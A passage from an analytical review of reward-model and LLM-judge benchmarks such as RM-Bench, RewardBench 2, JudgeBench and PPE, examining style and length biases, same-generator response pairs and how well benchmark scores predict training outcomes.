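$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

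where $\pi$ is the probability the trained model gives to the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the model before this training. When the earlier model isn't available, the team sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 1. The reward is then just the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token, so short responses have an advantage. This may or may not explain SOLAR's result, but it shows how a reward model could get a high Hard score for reasons unrelated to correctness.

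Wang and colleagues produced the same pattern deliberately, while testing a method called patterning that changes how much each training pair counts. Their reward model learned from 74,508 preference pairs. After training it once, they sampled many slightly altered copies of it and recorded how the losses on different pairs rose and fell together. For training pair $j$ and RM-Bench measure $i$, they calculated

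$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\text{Cov}\left(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on that measure, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the training pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. If the copies that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on Hard pairs, $\chi_{ij}$ is negative, and giving the training pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The team then set a target, which was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, and calculated the smallest change in weights that would produce it:

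$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu)_j$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the new weight of pair $j$, $d\mu$ is the target, $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of $\chi$ values, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The team then retrained the reward model with the new weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

Of the surface features, length correlated most strongly with the weights, at −0.23. To check whether correcting for length alone would have been enough, the team ran a second correction that set the weights by word count. Each weight started at 0.966 and fell by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which the chosen response's length advantage exceeded the average. A weight therefore turned negative at only 0.4 standard deviations, so many ordinary pairs would have had their labels reversed because the better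 answer was longer.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | +42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | +45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | +17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with a separate target for each kind of prompt | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | +29.4 |
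| Gemma 2 9B, length-only correction | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | −25.7 |

The length-only correction raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, well above the result of patterning. But Normal accuracy was 3.3 points lower than the uncorrected model's in the same run, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 74.0% to 64.6%. The reward model had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it was now biased towards short answers instead of long ones. Wang and colleagues note that they ran this correction only once, at one strength, and that a weaker one might do better.

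In the main result, patterning raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points, averaged over five runs, but Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, Normal by 1.5 and RewardBench 2 by 1.4. The reward model relied much less on style but was no better at finding errors. Reusing the weights on two other sizes of Gemma 2 raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 17.7 and 16.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, the weights had little effect.

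After patterning, Easy and Hard accuracy on chat were almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, but Normal accuracy was 74.3%. This suggests that style still influenced the choices, favoring elaborate answers on some prompts and plain ones on others. Opposing biases like these can cancel out, leaving an Easy–Hard gap near zero. They may also explain why Easy and Hard accuracy didn't both move to about 70.6%, the original Normal score, as they would have if patterning had only removed the style bonus.

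The version with a separate target for each kind of prompt gained less on Hard but raised the overall average by 1.7 points. It also lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is the better check because the targets came from RM-Bench itself, although the team also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

### Comparing published scores

Some work on correcting reward models emphasizes Hard accuracy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited only the last layer of five reward models and raised their average Hard accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%. They limited how far each edit could lower accuracy on ordinary preference data. Still, the 8.3-point gain could come from a weaker preference for elaborate answers, a new preference for plain ones, or better detection of errors. Changes in Easy and Normal accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

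Hard scores from different papers may not be comparable either. For the reward model InternLM2-7B, the original RM-Bench table gives 45.1% on Hard, while *BIASREDUCER* reports a baseline of 58.3%. That difference is about as large as the whole gain from patterning. A fair comparison uses scores that the same team measured before and after a change.

A judge that assesses content well and isn't much influenced by style should score highly on all three measures. In a table of published results that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M has the best scores on all three, with 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. Its developers trained it on a pool of 40 million preference pairs. A version trained on 26 million selected pairs scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%. A preference for plain answers can't explain either model's Hard score, because both models scored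 higher on Easy.

Training on so much data doesn't guarantee this result. A model of similar size in the same series, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1%. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public datasets, so a very large training set might contain similar material. Testing the model on new prompts would show how close it comes to 93.5% without any such overlap.

### Identical content with and without Markdown

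RM-Bench tests reward models, and its style variants mostly differ in length as well as formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of formatting on LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Five models from 2024 and 2025 compared the versions in both orders and could call a tie, which was the expected answer.

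The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always called a tie would score 0.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
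| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Four of the judges strongly preferred Markdown overall. GPT-4o preferred it only slightly on average, favouring Markdown for factual questions and prose for creative writing. Each figure for a single topic comes from only 20 comparisons, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

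Judges that prefer Markdown don't always prefer longer answers. In another part of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash padded short answers without adding new facts. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter versions (−0.12 on the same kind of scale), despite its strong preference for Markdown, while Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer ones (+0.44). RM-Bench's Easy and Hard scores would combine these two preferences. Asking a judge to reason step by step before answering weakened the preference for Markdown but didn't remove it. It fell from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude.

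To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and one volunteer each read 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would have the Markdown. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, plus or minus 13 points. On the same pairs, the judges' rates were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o.

Soumik concludes that the four high rates show bias rather than a real advantage in readability. The sample supports this only weakly, since one of the two readers ran the study and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Also, if 57% of readers preferred Markdown on every pair, a judge trying to predict the majority should choose Markdown every time, so a rate of 97% could reflect a mild preference applied consistently. The comparison can't show how strong the preference is, because both responses have the same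 content and the judge never has to accept worse content to get the format it prefers. RM-Bench's Hard pairs do test its strength, by making the judge choose between the style and the right answer.

### When readers really do prefer the formatting

When labels record what people prefer, a judge is right to favour formatting that readers want, so some of what these tests count as bias could be good judgement.

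The best evidence for this objection comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied five features of model writing: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a GPT-4o answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. The researchers then ran four reward models and three LLM judges on the same pairs.

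The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list structure, the lowest rate of the five features. The models chose lists very often, but people did too, mostly on the same pairs.

The team then tried to correct each bias. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure. The models had been choosing lists about as often as people did, so teaching them to avoid lists made them less accurate.

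This result seems to conflict with the 57% in Soumik's check. Bharadwaj and colleagues have stronger evidence because they used more pairs and far more readers. They also used different questions. They tested this feature on single-sentence queries that people had put to chatbots, many of which may suit a list, while a fifth of Soumik's full set of questions asked for creative writing. In a sample of ordinary training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators chose the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had one. How much people like structure probably depends on the question, so no single percentage can serve as the human standard for every benchmark.

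The objection therefore holds when the label records what people prefer, the two answers are about equally sound, and readers of that kind of question want the formatting. Under these conditions, a preference for Markdown in Soumik's pairs could be reasonable, at least for technical questions, where Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help. That preference would also fit Tan and colleagues' ordering, in which style matters only when both responses follow the instruction and are correct.

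In RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs, the label records whether the answer is right, so a judge that prefers the wrong answer has made an error. The chat pairs are less clear-cut, because a 40-token summary may leave out things the reader wanted, and some readers might prefer a full answer with one factual error to a correct but bare sentence. The pairings of two detailed answers, one with Markdown and one without, avoid this problem because both keep their full content. Reporting those pairings separately would isolate the effect of formatting better than Hard accuracy does.

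Correcting a style preference too far also causes errors, as patterning showed on RM-Bench's innocent but alarming-sounding questions. The right response to these is a helpful answer, which is naturally longer than a refusal. After the correction, the share of Easy pairs in which the reward model preferred the helpful answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the team reset the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy on the Easy pairs recovered to 83.0%, and overall Hard accuracy stayed at 57.0%.

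## What do same-generator pairs leave uncontrolled, and what new bias do they bring?

Using one model to write both responses removes the differences between two models' habits, but that model's right and wrong responses can still look different. For example, GPT-4o wrote both responses to each of RM-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding questions. The right response to these questions is a helpful answer, which is usually longer than a refusal, so a judge could often pick it by length.

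### When style tracks correctness within one model

The earlier formula for chosen and rejected responses also applies to one model's output. If the model formats a share $c$ of its right responses and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, a judge that looks only for formatting scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c - w)$$

A model might use numbered steps for problems it can solve and a loose paragraph for those it can't. Suppose it uses numbered steps in 70% of its right responses and 50% of its wrong ones, independently within each pair. Out of 100 pairs, on average, 35 have numbered steps only in the right response, 15 have them only in the wrong one, and 50 have them in both or neither. A judge that ignores content, picks the response with numbered steps, and guesses when the formats match gets the 35 and half of the 50 right, for a score of 60%. If the two rates are swapped,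 it scores 40%.

The response labeled correct can also be worse written than the rejected ones. One of the original constraints for RewardBench 2's instruction-following prompts required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. A response that follows this rule will probably read badly, so a judge that favors fluent prose would pick a response that breaks it. Malik and colleagues removed the strictest word-level constraints for this reason, even though one model writes all four responses to each of these prompts.

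Right and wrong responses match more closely in some parts of RM-Bench than in others. The table gives their average lengths in tokens, with the right response first.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

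In mathematics, the average lengths of right and wrong answers are within 1% of each other in every style. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are on average 16% longer than the right ones, with or without Markdown. The safety averages are harder to interpret because they combine prompts where the right response is a full answer with prompts where it is a refusal, so large length differences in opposite directions may partly cancel out.

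The 66-token gap in chat would help a judge more if the gap varied less from pair to pair. If the differences follow a bell curve, the wrong answer is longer in about 75% of pairs with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and in about 59% with a standard deviation of 300. The smaller spread seems more likely, since each wrong answer in chat is an altered copy of the right one.

This gap affects RM-Bench's Normal score for chat, which is meant to compare answers in matching styles. In two of the three Normal pairings, the wrong answer is longer on average, so a judge that favors longer answers loses points and one that favors shorter answers gains them. The gap also affects the two pairings that come closest to isolating Markdown. The right answer is only 17 tokens longer than the wrong one when it alone has Markdown, but 138 tokens shorter when only the wrong answer has it. In mathematics,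 the same two length differences are nearly equal, at 216 and 220 tokens.

### Errors made on request

The difference between chat and mathematics probably comes from how Liu and colleagues obtained the wrong answers. In mathematics, both responses came from the same instruction, but in chat, GPT-4o inserted errors into its own finished answers. Inserting a false claim usually makes the answer longer. It can also leave a sentence that doesn't fit the rest of the answer, or a detail that no model would produce when asked for an accurate answer.

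One rejected answer in RewardBench 2's Factuality domain may contain such a detail. Asked about the differences between Test and one-day cricket, it mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches. The domain mixes ordinary mistakes with errors the model was asked to make, and an invented rule with an invented name looks more like a requested error.

Malik and colleagues tested whether it matters if a model makes errors on its own or on request. They built versions of the Factuality set with only ordinary errors, only requested errors, or both. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only ordinary errors, and the team concluded that reward models are good at detecting errors made on request.

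The result doesn't show what the reward models responded to. The requested errors may have left traces in the style, or they may have been more obvious as errors. One test would be to have the model edit both answers, inserting a false statement into one and an equally long true statement into the other. Both answers would then carry any traces of editing, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons of two rewrites.

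Ordinary mistakes avoid this problem but are harder to collect, because the builder needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Malik and colleagues used requested errors for more than half of the Factuality items, partly to get enough items. JudgeBench uses only ordinary mistakes, and its way of finding them creates a different bias.

### Hard for the model that wrote them

JudgeBench uses questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong, so the pairs may be especially hard for GPT-4o itself to judge. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and tested it by building a second set of pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General knowledge accounts for 57% of the 270 pairs in that set, compared with 44% of the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o.

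To adjust for this difference, the middle column of the table below shows each judge's average score on GPT-4o's pairs, with each subject weighted by its share of the Claude set.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | GPT-4o's pairs, adjusted for subject | Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 63.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.9 |

The adjustment changes little, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain the results. Claude is 8 points ahead of GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs and 9 points behind on its own pairs. A leaderboard that used only one set would therefore rank the two models differently depending on which one wrote the pairs.

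Both judges score lower on Claude's pairs, which suggests that those pairs are also harder in general. We can separate the two effects roughly by assuming that they add up and that judging its own pairs costs each model the same number of points, $b$. Let $d$ be the extra difficulty of Claude's pairs for any judge. When Claude moves from GPT-4o's pairs to its own, it loses $d + b$. When GPT-4o moves from its own pairs to Claude's, it loses $d - b$:

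$$d + b = 63.8 - 44.8 = 19.0 \qquad d - b = 55.4 - 53.9 = 1.5$$

This gives about 10 points for $d$ and 9 for $b$. The limited number of pairs alone gives each estimate a margin of error of about 6 points. The penalty for judging one's own pairs therefore looks real, but it accounts for only about half of Claude's fall. Tan and colleagues attribute the rest to Claude being the stronger reasoner, which makes its right and wrong responses harder for any judge to tell apart.

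The choice of questions is enough to produce the penalty that a judge shows on pairs it wrote. The pipeline discards every question that the writer always gets right, and the writer would probably have judged those well. GPT-4o's set can still include questions that Claude always solves, so we would expect Claude to do worse on the questions in its own set even if another model had written the responses. A judge's preference for its own text can't explain the penalty, because the judge wrote both responses. Having Claude judge GPT-4o's responses to the questions in Claude's set would show whether authorship adds to the penalty.

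The prompt may make the penalty larger because it has the judge write its own answer before comparing the responses. If Claude repeats the mistake in that answer, it will tend to agree with the response that contains the mistake.

Tan and colleagues argue that the bias affects only the model that wrote the pairs, so the others can still be compared fairly. They report that the gaps between the other models they tested were similar on both sets. This may not hold for every judge, because a smaller model from the same family as the writer, or one trained on the writer's judgments, could miss some of the same errors.

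The difficulty of a set like this also depends on the judge. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran newer judges on GPT-4o's pairs and counted a judgment as correct only when the judge was right with the responses in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.3%, and GPT-4o scored 51.1%. Questions at the edge of GPT-4o's ability have become fairly easy for the best of these judges.

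### How scores change with the generator

The same team tested what happens to scores when a different model writes the errors. Their benchmark has 2,092 questions on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a flawed answer to each question, following instructions to make one of four kinds of error: invent a fact, reverse a logical relation, turn a qualified claim into an absolute one, or leave out an essential condition. GPT-4o also rated how subtle each error was, from 1 to 5, and tried again up to three times when the rating was below 4.

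The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers to 200 of the questions, 50 for each kind of error, using the same instructions. They kept the questions and correct answers unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's accuracy changed. The last row shows how closely the rankings of the seven judges match between the two versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

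| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −38.0 | −22.0 | −17.0 | −12.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −37.0 | −24.0 | −26.0 | −5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −22.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −31.0 | −10.0 | −9.0 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −30.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −30.0 | −5.0 | −7.0 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −40.0 | −21.9 | −12.0 | −16.0 |
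| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

Every score fell, by an average of 17.8 points when counting a fifth measure of whether judges were right in both orders. The judges' rankings mostly stayed the same, except on omissions, where their scores on Claude's version were within 10 points of one another. With 50 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Scores on one model's errors therefore can't be compared with scores on another's, but the judges' ranking may still be informative.

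However, only the set with GPT-4o's wrong answers includes same-generator pairs. The correct answers came from the source datasets, and GPT-4o expanded the multiple-choice ones into short explanations. In the full benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both answers for about 57% of the questions, and the rest pair a person's correct answer with a wrong one from GPT-4o. When Claude wrote the wrong answers instead, no pair had the same writer on both sides.

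The drop has at least two possible causes. Claude may write more convincing errors, or judges may prefer its writing style, which now appears only in the wrong answers. The subtlety ratings were nearly the same for the two versions (3.88 for Claude's and 3.82 for GPT-4o's), but this is weak evidence that the errors were equally hard to spot, because the ratings came from GPT-4o, which ranked sixth of the seven judges on the full benchmark. Having Claude write the correct answers as well would remove the difference in style and show how much of the drop remained.

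Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average drop of the seven, although it had written the wrong answers. A strong preference for its own text should have made its drop larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did fall on JudgeBench, but JudgeBench selected questions that Claude had got wrong in some attempts. Here, Claude was instructed to make an error, and the questions weren't selected for being hard for it. The contrast suggests that the penalty on JudgeBench comes mostly from the choice of questions, but it can't confirm this because the two tests used different Claude models and different tasks.

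### Do judges miss their own model's errors?

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested more directly whether a model overlooks errors in answers it has written. In the systems they studied, a language model answers questions from source passages. For each of 300 questions, they changed one fact throughout the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. All three then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

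The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose changes passed all of the team's checks. For each answer, it compares the judge that wrote it with the other two:

$$\Delta = Y_{\text{writer}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Y_{\text{other 1}} + Y_{\text{other 2}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the judge reports an error and 0 if it doesn't. Because all three judges see the same answer, differences in quality and style between the writers can't affect the comparison. On answers that repeated the planted falsehood, $\Delta$ averaged −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. Models caught the falsehood in their own answers about as often as the other judges did.

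Some judges report more errors than others no matter who wrote the answer, so the results for individual models may be less worrying than they look. GPT caught 3.8 percentage points fewer of the falsehoods in its own answers than the other judges did, Grok caught 3.7 points fewer, and Gemini caught 6.0 points more. The next table shows the percentage of falsehoods that each judge caught.

| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
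|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

Gemini had the highest figure on every model's answers. It led the average of the other two judges by about 6 points on its own answers and by an average of about 6 on the rest, so its higher figure reflects a stricter judge overall. Relative to the other judges, GPT and Grok were each only about one point lower on their own answers than on other models' answers. Each model's figures have intervals of several points, so none of these differences indicates a blind spot.

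One result could indicate some leniency by judges toward their own answers. Among answers that avoided the planted falsehood, the judge that had written the answer reported an error 4.3 points less often than the other two (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). Selvam and Ghosh warn against reading this as fewer false alarms, because these answers could contain other errors. Human reviewers checked 25 of the reports that had looked like false alarms and found none that clearly were. Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to a mismatch between their labels, which cover only the planted falsehood, and the judges' task of finding any error. But if most of the reports were correct, judges missed more real errors in their own answers than the other judges did, though 25 cases are too few to settle this.

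The study also doesn't address the JudgeBench penalty. Its judges checked single answers instead of choosing between two, and the planted errors came from altered passages. A judge with the original passage can find such an error by comparing the texts. It has no similar reference for a mistake that comes from its own faulty reasoning, and it may repeat that reasoning when it judges.

### How a shared generator cancels a reward model's lean

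Reward models can also favour responses from a particular language model. Malik and colleagues gave reward models responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and compared how each reward model ranked the responses. They used ranks because different reward models score on different scales. The responses didn't need to be equally good, since every reward model ranked the same set.

Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tülu ranked their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the comparison included only reward models with the same training data. Reward models trained on the Tülu preference data, which includes Tülu's own responses, also favoured Tülu more than those trained on another dataset.

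A simple model shows what this does to a pair. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of its assessment of the content, $m$, and a bonus $b$ that depends only on the generator. If generator $g$ wrote the chosen response and generator $h$ the rejected one, the difference in score is

$$m_{\text{chosen}} - m_{\text{rejected}} + b_g - b_h$$

Suppose a reward model built on Qwen scores the chosen response 0.3 higher on content and adds a bonus of 0.5 to anything Qwen wrote. If Llama wrote the chosen response and Qwen the rejected one, the rejected response wins by 0.2. If Qwen wrote both, both get the bonus and the chosen response wins by 0.3. The bonus can also hide mistakes in judging content, because a chosen response from Qwen would beat a rejected one from Llama even if its content scored up to 0.5 lower.

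Using one generator for both responses cancels only the part of the score bonus that they share. If the reward model favours text that its base model would be likely to write, one of Qwen's responses may resemble such text more than another does. That difference remains in the scores, and it affects accuracy if correct responses resemble such text more or less often than wrong ones.

In RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following domain, one model writes all four responses to each prompt, so the constant part of a reward model's lean for or against that model cancels within the prompt. The builders used five models across the domain, so it doesn't consist entirely of prompts on which one particular model often fails.

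## Which kind of pair better predicts how a reward model performs in use?

In reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, a reward model scores competing responses from one language model. Same-generator pairs resemble this task more closely than cross-generator pairs, which resemble the comparisons a leaderboard uses to rank language models.

Pairs written by one model only partly resemble what a reward model scores in use. The model that wrote a benchmark's responses is seldom the one a developer wants to train, and GPT-4o's mistakes may not look like those of a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also changes the language model during training, so the reward model can end up scoring text unlike anything the language model wrote at the start. Responses from many models might cover more of the text a reward model will have to score than responses from one.

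To settle this, researchers have to score several reward models on a benchmark, put each one to use, and check whether the higher scorers give better results.

### RM-Bench's twelve points

Liu and colleagues did this with four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series. Each had learned from a different set of 60,000 human or machine preferences, and each had a matching language model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared the reward models' benchmark scores with the language models' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

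Four reward models and three kinds of task give 12 data points, which is consistent with both p-values. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so the data can't show that either benchmark predicts performance in use, or that one predicts it better than the other. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the points as independent although each reward model supplies three of them.

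The team also used RM-Bench's Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but its Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that models nearly always write code in Markdown. This is reasonable, but a different choice might have changed the correlation. RM-Bench also differs from RewardBench in its prompts, difficulty and style variants, as well as its generators. Liu and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold with other base models or training methods.

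In a narrower test, they checked whether a reward model's Hard accuracy on chat predicts how much a language model trained with it relies on style. They compared each language model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat test, with and without a correction for length and Markdown. Language models whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy lost less from the correction. But a reward model that simply prefers plain answers also gets a high Hard score, as SOLAR's results suggested, and a language model trained with it would lose little from the correction too.

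### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts both kinds of pair in one benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its human-preference part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, each between responses from two of 20 models. Its correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests. For each prompt, one of four models wrote 32 responses, and a program checked whether each was correct. The team dropped prompts that a model almost always or almost never got right. The accuracy measure uses five pairs from each set of 32, each with one right and one wrong response.

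The team then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on pairs selected using a different reward model. Llama first generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model ranked highest became the chosen response, and one from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then compared the trained copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

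The table gives the resulting Arena scores, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178. The last column gives RM-Bench averages for the five reward models that are also in Liu and colleagues' top 20.

| Reward model | Arena score after training | PPE correctness accuracy | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% | – |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% | – |
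| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% | 69.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% | – |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% | 68.3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% | 69.5% |

Accuracy on the human-preference pairs predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.60 for correctness accuracy (calculated from the figures in the table). This held even though the human-preference pairs compare responses from different models, while training compared only responses from one model.

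With nine reward models, that lead could easily be chance. It also has a simpler explanation than the choice of generators, which is that both the outcome and the labels on the human-preference pairs came from votes on Chatbot Arena. Most of the training prompts came from there too. A fairer comparison would collect human votes on pairs of responses from one model.

Style may contribute to the 0.77. When Frick and colleagues used Arena scores adjusted for style, the correlations for human-preference pairs fell slightly and those for correctness pairs didn't change.

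Frick and colleagues also used the human-preference data to compare each reward model's ranking of the 20 generators with the voters' ranking. This is the leaderboard task, and reward models can be good at it. Athene-RM-70B matched the voters' preferences on only 66.6% of pairs, but its ranking of the generators had a rank correlation of 0.93 with theirs. Yet across the nine reward models, success at ranking generators had almost no correlation with the Arena scores after training. Frick and colleagues think the ranking is too coarse a measure. Another possible explanation is that knowing which generators are better is of little use when one model writes all the candidates.

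The correctness pairs also contain surface clues. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably scores responses by length, was right on only 31% of the coding pairs. If so, always picking the shorter response would be right about 69% of the time, more often than every reward model in the table except OffsetBias.

### Why did RewardBench fail among the top reward models?

RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the Arena scores. RewardBench's pairing of strong and weak generators may not be the reason, because RM-Bench does no better on the five reward models in the table. Their RM-Bench averages have a correlation of about −0.6 with their Arena scores, even though GPT-4o wrote both responses to most RM-Bench prompts. Five reward models within three points of each other can't establish that RM-Bench scores are negatively correlated with Arena scores in general, but using one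 generator did not prevent a negative correlation here.

The choice of reward models may matter more. Frick and colleagues picked popular ones that did well on RewardBench, and when models score about the same on a benchmark, the differences between them are mostly noise. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely on other teams' reward models than on their own, and they suggest such tuning as a possible cause.

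### Best-of-N results for RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 mixes responses from different models in most of its domains, but it still predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the responses, and the prompts came from seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

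A correlation like this depends heavily on how much the reward models differ. For 17 of them, the paper also gives scores on four other benchmarks, so the benchmarks can be compared on the same outcomes. Three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by reversing labels in their training data. The table shows correlations calculated from the published scores, with and without those three.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the competing responses | Best-of-N, all 17 | Best-of-N, without the bad three | PPO, without the bad three |
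|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Often a strong and a weak model | 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly a mixture of models | 0.91 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | Mostly one model | 0.96 | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE correctness | One model | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE human preference | Two different models | 0.99 | 0.88 | −0.29 |

Every benchmark looks excellent when all 17 reward models are included, because each one separates the working models from the broken ones. The benchmarks differ only when the comparison is limited to the 14 working models.

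RM-Bench and PPE's correctness part, the two benchmarks built mainly on same-generator pairs, predict this outcome better than RewardBench and RewardBench 2. This supports testing reward models on the kind of pair they judge in use. But PPE's human-preference part has the highest figure, and all its pairs come from two different models. Shared voters can't explain this result, as they might for the Arena scores, because the outcome here consists mostly of tests with right answers and has no obvious link to the human votes.

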